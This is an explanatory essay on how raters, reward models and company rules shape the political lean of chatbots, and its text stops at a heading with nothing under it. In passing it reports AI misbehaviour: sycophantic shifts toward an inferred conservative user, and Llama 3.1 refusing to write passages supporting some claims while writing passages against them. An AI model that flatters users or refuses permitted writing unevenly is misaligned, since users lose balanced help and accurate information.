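The people on the websites where researchers find raters may lean to one side politically. For *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers hired people on Prolific, which supplies paid participants for studies. In one task, 73% were Democrats and 27% were Republicans. The researchers recruited only from the groups they were studying, so these figures don't show the makeup of Prolific's users as a whole. However, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aimed for political balance on the same site and still ended up with an imbalance. Of their 1,095 participants in the United States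 and Germany, 587 were on the liberal side and 208 on the conservative side. A provider that doesn't try to balance its raters may well end up with a less balanced group.

### What raters compare

InstructGPT's labellers usually ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Probably few of the prompts were political, but instructions written for ordinary prompts can still affect political answers. OpenAI told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. Such a model would presumably also hedge about the minimum wage, whatever its raters thought about wages.

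Other instructions discouraged hedging. The guidance for the final evaluation gave the example of a question asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, and OpenAI wanted the answer to say so instead of calling the matter unclear. A labeller's politics have little room to affect this judgment because there is a fact to check, whereas no such fact settles whether the minimum wage should rise.

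Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but did the reverse in the final evaluation. If a user had asked for a rousing speech against the minimum wage, a labeller following the training rules might have favoured a more rousing response even if it contained a doubtful statistic.

Anthropic gave its workers less guidance. For one dataset, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For another, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two. Two workers could follow these instructions correctly and still disagree about which of two answers on illegal immigration was more harmful. One might choose an answer that used harsh words about migrants, and the other an answer that dismissed worries about crime.

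*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic replaced human judgements of harm with an AI's but kept human feedback on helpfulness, so people still decided whether an answer about wages was useful. A rater who thinks the minimum wage should rise may honestly judge an answer more useful because it agrees with her.

### How providers combine the choices

To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so it usually had no ratings to combine. If two labellers disagreed about the minimum wage, they would have given opposite verdicts on similar prompts, so nobody would have seen a split vote, and the reward model would have ended up somewhere in between.

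When several raters judge the same pair of answers, majority voting exaggerates the more common view. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends raising the minimum wage over one that recommends against it, a panel of three chosen at random will have a majority for the first answer about 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85% of the time.

A provider can also reverse the result by discarding weak preferences. Anthropic let its workers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Suppose six of ten raters prefer L, three of them only barely, and the other four firmly prefer R. Without the weak preferences, R wins four to three. Dropping weak preferences is defensible, since people who hardly care perhaps shouldn't outvote people who do. But it is still a rule for counting votes, even if the engineers who adopted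 it were only trying to remove noise.

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings, using judgements of toxicity, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or threatening language. They scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous verdicts by 0.039. The last comparison is not quite fair, because requiring unanimity leaves much less data to train on. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because both produce one verdict per answer, and averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229. An average still partly reflects the ratings of the minority, and that information seems to have helped in this experiment.

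### How training can amplify a majority

After collecting the choices, the provider fits a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard version. If the two answers have scores $r_L$ and $r_R$, the probability that a rater prefers L is

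$$P(L \succ R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_L - r_R)}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Given enough comparisons of L and R, the best fit is the one where this probability equals the share of raters, $p$, who chose L. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

$$r_L - r_R = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If 60% prefer L, it is ln(1.5), or 0.405.

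A chatbot trained only to score highly would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model's probability of giving an answer $y$, $\pi$ for the trained model's probability, and $b$ for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average of

$$r(y) - b \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

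At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from R to L can bring no further gain, so this expression must have the same value for both answers. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi(L)}{\pi(R)} = \frac{\pi_0(L)}{\pi_0(R)} \times e^{(r_L - r_R)/b}$$

In words, training multiplies the starting odds of L over R by exp(gap/b). A small $b$ means a weak penalty and a large change.

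Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and 60% of raters prefer L. With $b$ = 1, the trained model gives L 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $b$ = 0.1, the odds of L become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives L about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the model would give L for other majorities and penalties.

| Raters who prefer L | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
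|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the preference of a 40% minority almost disappears from the model's answers, and the starting model's leaning matters less. If the starting model favoured R by three to one, the trained model would give L a third of the time with $b$ = 1, but 95% of the time with $b$ = 0.1.

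OpenAI set the penalty at 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, the formula, taken literally, turns a 60% majority into odds of more than 600 million to one. InstructGPT almost certainly never behaved like that, which is a good reason not to treat the formula as a forecast.

For one thing, it describes the end point of training, and engineers can stop long before then. OpenAI also mixed some of the original pre-training task into InstructGPT's training, which kept its output closer to ordinary text.

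The example also allows only two answers, but a real chatbot can write a third that sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of L and R might both prefer it to the answer they oppose. If raters preferred it overall, training would amplify balance instead of a slant. This is quite realistic, given the evidence that people tend to prefer neutral answers on politics.

Bradley–Terry also assumes that a single scale of quality can describe everyone's choices. A 60% share for L could mean that six raters in ten always choose L and the other four never do, or that every rater chooses L six times in ten. The gap is 0.405 in both cases, even though the raters are politically divided in the first and only unsure in the second.

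Finally, the calculation assumes that the reward model has captured the raters' preferences accurately. In practice, the model estimates those preferences from related examples and can exaggerate them. In the data behind several widely used reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet when the researchers tested the reward models on pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges in more than half of cases, generally because the models favored jargon too much. This study was about style, but a reward model could exaggerate a weak political pattern in the same way.

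### Experiments that vary raters' politics

This matters mainly if liberals and conservatives rate answers differently. Two experiments have tested whether they do, and whether any difference carries over into a model.

*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) studied the labelling of speech, not the training of chatbots. The researchers collected 3,750 YouTube comments posted under American cable news videos on LGBTQ+ topics. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent each labelled every comment as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant in its attitude to LGBTQ+ people. The researchers then trained three classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, from the same open model, Meta's Llama 3, each on one group's labels. They ran all three on 50,000 new comments from each of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC.

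They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Groups compared | Agreement between people | Agreement between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The classifiers agreed with one another more than the people did, presumably because training averages out individual quirks, but the partisan difference remained. For example, one of the new comments came from an admirer of the television host Tucker Carlson who nevertheless attacked the ban on transgender people in the military. The classifier trained on Republican labels marked it as negative, while the other two marked it as positive.

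These differences are moderate, and their size is hard to interpret. Only one person from each group labelled each comment, so nobody knows how often two Republicans would have agreed. Even Democrats and independents disagreed a good deal. The parties are also unusually far apart on this topic, so raters judging answers about tariffs or school funding might differ less.

The experiment by Ali and colleagues is closer to how providers train chatbots. Participants rated answers to prompts about gender for toxicity and emotional awareness, meaning how well an answer recognises and considers the user's feelings. Many of the prompts were provocative, such as one asking why women are "such a pain". Conservatives had 27% greater odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, but the two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity.

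The researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives and used each set to fine-tune seven small open models (1 to 14 billion parameters), without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each resulting answer was emotionally aware. Across the seven models, the versions trained on liberal ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservative ratings (p = 0.010). The raters' politics had no significant effect on toxicity (p = 0.500).

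A difference of five points is real but small. In the same study, switching between averaging ratings and taking a majority vote changed toxicity by about 0.07. The scales differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but Ali and colleagues also concluded that technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' demographics.

Another problem is that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may be politically biased. When Pofcher and colleagues had it label their YouTube comments without special training, its labels matched the Democrats' 60% of the time and the Republicans' 55%. If it also judges emotional awareness more as liberal raters do, models trained on liberal ratings would score higher partly for that reason. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

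More importantly, neither experiment measured a chatbot's political positions. Ali and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on liberal ratings would recommend a higher minimum wage, or write a weaker essay against one. Their results make it plausible that raters' politics can influence a chatbot's political positions, and suggest that the effect on related matters is modest. Audits of finished reward models instead look for a political preference in the scores those models give.

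### The raters behind current models

The lawyers, doctors and other professionals who now work as raters may well differ politically from young freelancers in Manila and Dhaka, but there seem to be no public figures showing in which direction.

Ordinary users have become raters too. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a ChatGPT screen where the user chooses between two responses, and presume that OpenAI uses such choices to train future reward models. These users haven't passed a screening test and don't follow rating instructions. The people who use ChatGPT and choose to respond may also differ from the wider electorate in ways that nobody outside the company can measure.

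OpenAI published how many labellers worked on InstructGPT, how it selected them, how often they agreed and how strong the training penalty was. OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published the equivalent for their current models. Coyne surveyed landmark papers on human feedback methods and found that they often explain decisions about raters only partly or not at all. Lodoen and Orchard say that users cannot know who the annotators are or what biases they might have.

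Researchers don't have much better information. Lodoen and Orchard describe OpenAI's annotators, in the present tense, as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi. They cite another paper for this, but the description seems to come from a survey that 19 InstructGPT labellers answered in 2022. To apply the amplification formula to today's ChatGPT, researchers would need to know what share of its raters prefer each kind of political answer and how strongly OpenAI penalises departures from the starting model. OpenAI does not appear to publish either number.

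## How much of the tilt comes from raters

*IssueBench* (2025) tested models on writing tasks about American politics. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues, but the results could not show why.

The tilt has four main possible sources: the pre-training corpus, raters' preferences, training for truthfulness or harmlessness, and rules that companies choose deliberately. They should have different effects. If the tilt comes from the corpus, a base model should lean before any rater has judged its answers. If it comes from raters, it should appear or grow once training on their choices begins, and a different group of raters should produce a different tilt. Training for truthfulness should move a model only on questions where the evidence favours one side, while training for harmlessness should lead to unequal refusals or warnings. Deliberate rules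 should make companies' models differ even when the models learned from similar text.

The causes can also overlap. A rater who marks down an answer because it counts as harmful under the rating instructions is passing on the company's rule, whatever she thinks of it.

### Reward models trained on preferences and on facts

Reward models are a natural place to look for raters' politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. They told it to keep the two similar in style and length, and read samples to check that it had. Then they recorded the score that various reward models gave each statement.

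They began with three open reward models whose makers had trained them on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Reward scores have no natural unit, so Fulay and colleagues divided the difference between the two averages by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within each side. Suppose left-leaning statements average 0.6, right-leaning ones average 0.4, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.5. The effect size is then

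$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4}{0.5} = 0.4$$

If the scores on both sides follow a bell curve with that spread, a random left-leaning statement would outscore a random right-leaning one about 61% of the time.

Raters with left-leaning opinions could have caused the tilt. To test whether reward models would lean left without them, Fulay and colleagues trained new ones only on factual data. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets separately: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers from AI models, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other AI models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

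Fulay and colleagues had not expected this and tested two possible explanations. The first was that political material had slipped into the factual data. A keyword search followed by manual checks found some in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed it before training, so it cannot explain the lean. The second was writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" unusually often, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test this, they trained a much simpler program that only counts words and short phrases. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by AI models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relation to the reward models' lean, which remains unexplained for those datasets.

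The lean also varied by topic. The table shows how far the left-leaning statement was ahead on five topics, based on the study's regression results. A negative number means the right-leaning statement was ahead. The columns use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
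| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning statement on taxation higher than the left-leaning one. Raters who simply liked left-wing positions would probably have liked them on taxes too, so partisanship among raters doesn't explain even the first column very well.

The 11 cases out of 12 are also less independent than they sound, because they share three base models of the same family. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's politics for no obvious reason. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original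 model's, but they were usually similar to each other and showed no clear direction. Training the Pythia models on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled would be a useful control for Fulay's experiment. If the models still leaned left, learning to recognise truth could not be the cause.

### What reward models inherit from the corpus

Engineers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, so its scores can reflect pre-training as well as raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom",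 although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two base models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference in values narrowed only during about the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. When they added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, it still differed from the other two even with that much data.

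The experiment means that a left-leaning reward model is weak evidence of left-leaning raters, although love and freedom are not party positions and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with political statements. It also suggests a source for Fulay's unexplained lean. Pythia's pre-training corpus, The Pile, contains 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, the highest ratio of the four pre-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. However, Pythia was the model whose answers matched its corpus least closely, so this explanation remains a guess.

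UltraRM, one of Fulay's three ordinary reward models, was trained partly on AI feedback, so some of the preferences it learned came from another model rather than from human raters.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whose opinions reward models favour. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, turned each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, not university-educated liberals. They matched some religious groups and people at the ideological extremes less well. The order of the political parties was also much the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83.

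Two of the seven appear to be reward models that favoured left-leaning statements in Fulay's test. Both results could be correct, since a model can prefer the left-leaning half of a pair and still resemble Southerners on questions about family or science. But Elle's method may also overstate a model's resemblance to groups with mixed opinions. A reward model that hardly distinguishes between the possible answers will give them nearly equal percentages, so it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided.

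### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version should show what post-training adds. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that base models leaned further right than fine-tuned ones, which helped prompt Fulay's study. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues also found in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025) that fine-tuning generally increased models' liberal lean. They attribute the lean to liberal training text, human feedback, the liberal frameworks that dominate academic ethics, and safety training.

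Some of Neuman and colleagues' evidence that human feedback contributes to the tilt comes from chatbots' explanations of themselves. ChatGPT, for example, pointed to human labellers "who emphasize compassion, equality, anti-discrimination, and inclusion". A chatbot has no record of who rated its answers, so this is probably a plausible guess based on what people have written about AI. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot reliably explain their own reasoning.

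*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found nearly the opposite effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where post-training replaced partisanship in both directions with balance. Tam gave the base and post-trained versions 84 unfinished sentences to complete. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and set out arguments for and against abortion access.

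To see how post-training had changed the model, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in its internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the base model towards particular partisan themes made its sentences more partisan, but the post-trained model's text stayed balanced under the same push. The post-trained model still contained the partisan information, but post-training had stopped it from using that information under normal conditions.

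Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from quizzes that don't allow a balanced answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because models have also leaned left in tests that let them write freely. But test format does affect comparisons with base models, which often answer quizzes erratically. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian lean mainly in larger models that responded reliably to the statements. When a model responded unreliably, a position near the centre mostly meant that the test had detected little. The same problem may affect *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025), which found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning German parties. Post-training and greater size may therefore both strengthen an existing lean and make it easier to measure.

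Following one model through every stage of training gives better evidence. Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main pre-training corpus. The ratio was 6.3 in the ideal answers that the model learned to imitate, and 4.5 in the preference comparisons used afterwards. But before training on either, the base model already leaned the same way as the finished one in all eight policy areas, though the lean was not statistically significant in two of them. The preference comparisons therefore cannot have created that lean.

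This also counts against harmlessness training as the original source of OLMo's political lean. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options across the training stages of a larger model in the same family, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat from the base model through training on ideal answers, then jumped once training on comparisons of chat answers began. It did not appear in a related model trained on comparisons of reasoning quality. If harmlessness had produced the political lean, the lean should have first appeared at the same point as this preference. The two studies used models of different sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive. Preference training also doesn't change every social attitude. In the much smaller OLMo 2 1B, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured a stereotype score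 of 0.591 before training on comparisons and 0.599 after it.

### What preference data changes

The most direct evidence on raters' comparisons comes from *Value Drifts* by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and repeatedly tested them on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

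Most of the change came early, when the models learned to imitate ideal answers. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Another dataset, Alpaca, contained mostly supportive answers, and training on it raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach political values. Training on WildChat passed on the tendencies of an earlier OpenAI model, and so perhaps the decisions of people who had rated that model years before.

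Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of preferences, one from Anthropic's early human raters. The stances changed fairly little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style or length but took much the same position. But on the other dataset, UltraFeedback, reinforcement learning with a reward model raised support on climate change by 0.20, and another method raised it by 0.27. On most topics, the earlier training still mattered more. Bhatia and colleagues note that a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others reports a similar pattern for safety behaviour in Google's Gemini.

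Preference training can have a large effect when the data contains a clear political contrast. In another experiment, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers taking opposite sides and always marked the same side as better. Training directly on pairs that favoured support for immigration raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly changed the same model, because the penalty for departing from the starting model was too strong. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts, as the amplification formula would suggest. A provider whose raters often choose between opposing political answers could therefore see a much larger effect than one whose raters mostly choose between two styles.

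### Tilt or accuracy

Some answers look partisan because one party's supporters more often reject the facts. More Democrats than Republicans agree with a chatbot's statement that human activity is warming the climate, but climate scientists agree with it too. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues more generally that training models to be honest and harmless favours scientific consensus, fairness and care for vulnerable people. Companies do not train models to honour authority, loyalty or sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. He concludes that a left lean is the predictable result of good training, and that removing it would mean giving misinformation and prejudice equal weight.

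Hagendorff's argument is persuasive where one side denies well-established facts, but much less so on questions of value such as the death penalty. Harmlessness is even more open to interpretation. Many conservatives consider abortion or illegal immigration harmful, so a rule against harm favours the left only after someone has decided what counts as harm.

Hagendorff cites Fulay's experiment as support, suggesting that the models leaned left because they had learned to acknowledge scientific consensus. But Fulay and colleagues had removed the climate questions before training. The resulting reward models also leaned more than three times as far left on labour unions as on climate change, although the evidence on climate is much more one-sided.

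If the lean only reflected accuracy, models should not make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, using findings from leading economics and finance journals. They selected cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. If the minimum wage rose, for example, the first group might expect employment to hold up and the second might expect less hiring. Twenty models then predicted the published findings. On average, they were right 70.3% of the time when the finding matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the interventionist findings, and the gap remained after Lee and colleagues matched the questions for difficulty.

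Part of this gap may have nothing to do with ideology. Of the 878 findings that matched one side or the other, 57.7% matched the interventionist expectation. A model that answered half the questions correctly and picked the rest at random in that proportion would be right about 79% of the time on interventionist findings and 71% on market ones. But its errors would favour each side equally often, whereas the real models' errors favoured intervention in 15 of 20 cases. In closed models, errors towards intervention outnumbered errors towards the market by only about 2 in every 100 on average, compared with 7 in open models.

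The published evidence could explain much of the asymmetry in closed models, though a small tilt would remain. This test cannot rule out that the journals lean too, as critics of academic economics might argue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on market findings, so the usual pattern is not inevitable.

Two other studies found unequal treatment that accuracy cannot easily explain. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), ChatGPT rejected claims about Germany's right-wing AfD disproportionately often, even where it lacked the knowledge to tell whether they were wrong. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 refused to write passages supporting some claims about topics such as Donald Trump and Covid-19, but readily wrote passages against them. Safety training is a likely cause, since the model refused when it treated a claim as potentially harmful.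 A fact-checker who relied on these passages would have seen only the evidence against those claims, including any that were true.

### Company choices and the assumed user

Differences between companies' models are the best evidence for deliberate rules. On the *PoliticsBench* (2026) scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found xAI's models the most conservative on average, though still on the Democratic side when they answered as voters. xAI could have produced this difference through its choice of training text, raters or instructions, and the scores don't show which. They do suggest that a company can move its model away from the common position.

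*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that both the company and the training text influence a model's positions. China's DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other eight models mostly took the opposite side. But changing the language of the question altered models' positions more than any other method in the study. A company's rules presumably stay the same across languages, so this points to differences in the training text, although post-training may also work less well in languages with fewer examples.

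Some of the measured lean may also depend on whom a model takes the user to be. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models that leaned left when told nothing about the user. When the user was a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right, and these shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The study interprets this as accommodation to the user, with models perhaps treating an anonymous tester as someone on the left. Models that already lean left also have less room to move further left, which could explain some of the difference. If accommodation is the cause, raters may have contributed by rewarding answers that agreed with the user, even without holding left-wing views.

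### What can be attributed to raters

Raters' comparisons seem to be a minor source of the lean in open models, though they sometimes amplify it. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, models trained on White and Black raters' feedback differed in emotional awareness almost as much as models trained on liberal and conservative raters' feedback, so even there a rater's politics was not especially important. People who write ideal answers probably have more influence than people who compare answers. But AI models now write many of the ideal answers, which makes it hard to say whose preferences a new model learns.

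This evidence does not show what percentage of the tilt in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini comes from raters. Their providers do not release the base models, the ideal answers or the raters' choices, so outsiders cannot check whether the lean was present before post-training or whether the preferred answers differed politically from the rejected ones. A commercial provider may also collect far more political comparisons than the open datasets contain, or apply a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model.

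A provider could measure how much its raters contribute to the tilt by training two copies of the same model, one on its liberal raters' choices and one on its conservative raters' choices, with the same instructions and penalty. If the two copies answered political questions alike, the raters' own politics would explain little of the tilt. The instructions could still contribute, because both groups would have followed them.

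## What companies tell their raters and models about politics

Providers rarely publish their raters' instructions. In 2025, reporters obtained instructions used by xAI and by a contractor that rates answers for Apple, and both dealt directly with politics.

### Leaked instructions at xAI and Apple

In February 2025, Business Insider reported on the documents that xAI gave new "tutors", its term for raters. xAI told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to CBS News. It also told them that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The documents listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism among the "social phobias" Grok should avoid. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that xAI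 told reviewers to challenge answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

The rules about users' biases and false balance could appear in any provider's instructions. The warning about "woke ideology" is different because only left-leaning answers are likely to have that fault. A tutor might mark down an answer as woke for saying that a higher minimum wage would reduce racial inequality. The wording that journalists have quoted gives tutors no similar reason to be suspicious of an answer that dismisses minimum wages as socialism.

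xAI does not appear to have disputed the documents. Musk has long accused other AI companies of political correctness, and he wants xAI to have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". On this view, the instructions correct a lean that models already have. The tests of chatbots' politics give him some support, since most models do lean left. But raters who look for only one kind of slant can't tell when they have corrected enough, so somebody would have to keep measuring the result.

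The xAI team that applied such instructions had roughly 1,500 annotators before the company laid off about 500 of them, according to a September 2025 Business Insider report.

Apple's raters worked for TransPerfect, a contractor with around 200 people on the project in Barcelona, according to AppleInsider. Politico compared the guidelines they used in 2024 with a version that Apple issued in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. The older version classed "intolerance" as harmful behaviour and described it partly as "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". MobileSyrup (2025) relays Politico's finding that the new version dropped this passage and a mention of systemic racism. The new version still classed discrimination as harmful, but it listed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies as a "controversial" topic. According to the extracts in 9to5Mac, Apple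 also asked for more care with elections and vaccines, and for closer attention to what its AI said about Trump's supporters and Apple itself.

Apple and TransPerfect both denied that any policy had changed. AppleInsider, which considered Politico's report slanted, points out that neither company denied updating the guidelines regularly. The denials and the leak may both be accurate if Apple uses "policy" to mean its general principles, not the guidelines for applying them.

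Apple had to treat DEI somehow, and either version of its guidelines could be seen as political. Many conservatives oppose DEI policies without thinking of themselves as intolerant, and the old definition could have led a rater to mark their arguments as harmful. Many progressives would object that listing DEI as controversial gives its opponents undeserved respectability.

Neither leak shows whether or how the models' behavior changed. The Apple documents concern how people evaluated answers, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of Apple's AI before and after March 2025. Listing DEI as controversial could have led to more balanced answers, more refusals or no noticeable change.

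Independent tests of Grok don't suggest that xAI's instructions to its tutors had a quick effect. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's project, American readers still saw Grok as one of the most left-leaning models in the summer of 2025. Perhaps tutors saw few political answers, or disagreed about what counted as woke. The training data may also have mattered more than the tutors' work. Grok gave more conservative answers in several later tests, but xAI could have achieved that by other means, including its system prompt.

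### Four sets of published rules

Behaviour specifications are easier to study because providers publish them. OpenAI intended its first Model Spec, introduced in 2024, as guidelines for researchers and for the "AI trainers" who supply human feedback. It also planned to explore whether models could learn from the text directly. That version included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

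The table compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app, and the system prompts xAI published for Grok in 2025. xAI's prompts are working instructions for one product, while the other documents describe how a model ought to behave.

| Provider | The model's own opinions | Contested facts | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
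| OpenAI | None by default | Space in proportion to support and evidence | They can explicitly ask for a perspective |
| Anthropic | Claude generally keeps quiet on hot-button issues | Plain statements where the evidence is clear, several views where it is not | They can ask for a one-sided essay |
| Google | None unless the user asks | Several views where authoritative sources cannot settle the matter | They can ask for a particular view |
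| xAI | Allowed, but "non-partisan" | "Politically incorrect" claims allowed if well substantiated | Grok may ignore a demand for a partisan answer |

Suppose a user asks, "Should the minimum wage rise, or would that just destroy jobs?" The effect on jobs is a factual question, and economists have a good deal of evidence about it. Whether the wage should rise also depends on how much one cares about low-paid workers, small employers and prices.

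Under OpenAI's rules, GPT would summarise the evidence on jobs, giving more space to better-supported findings, and then describe the main positions without choosing one. Claude's answer under Anthropic's rules would be much the same. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with opposing politics and therefore keeps some opinions private. Claude may say it has a view on the minimum wage but politely decline to share it. Anthropic also warns against false balance, so Claude should not present a weak study as equal to a strong one just because they support different sides.

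Google's guidelines would again lead to an answer with several viewpoints. The test is whether primary-source facts or authoritative sources can settle the question. They may settle how many jobs a past increase eliminated, but not how much a lost job matters compared with a pay rise. Somebody still has to decide which sources are authoritative, and an economist at a trade union might give Google a different list from one at a restaurant owners' association.

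Grok would probably begin with a search. In 2025, xAI instructed it to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Under that instruction, Grok should assume a newspaper column is biased whether it argues for or against a higher wage. The instruction may affect conservatives less, since they tend to trust the mainstream media less and may cite it less. The prompts contained no equivalent warning about posts on X, which Musk also owns.

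The rules diverge more if the user adds, "Just say yes or no." xAI's prompt allowed Grok to disregard such a restriction when a subjective political question forced "a certain format or partisan response". Anthropic would let Claude decline, and Google's guidelines seem to allow Gemini to give an opinion. OpenAI's rules cover a user who wants the case for or against a higher wage, but this user has asked GPT to choose the side itself, so there is no requested perspective to follow. If GPT complies, the choice will probably reflect whatever lean it acquired in training. Convovo's election prompt made the same kind of demand when it ordered models to name one candidate.

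### What changed in OpenAI's rules

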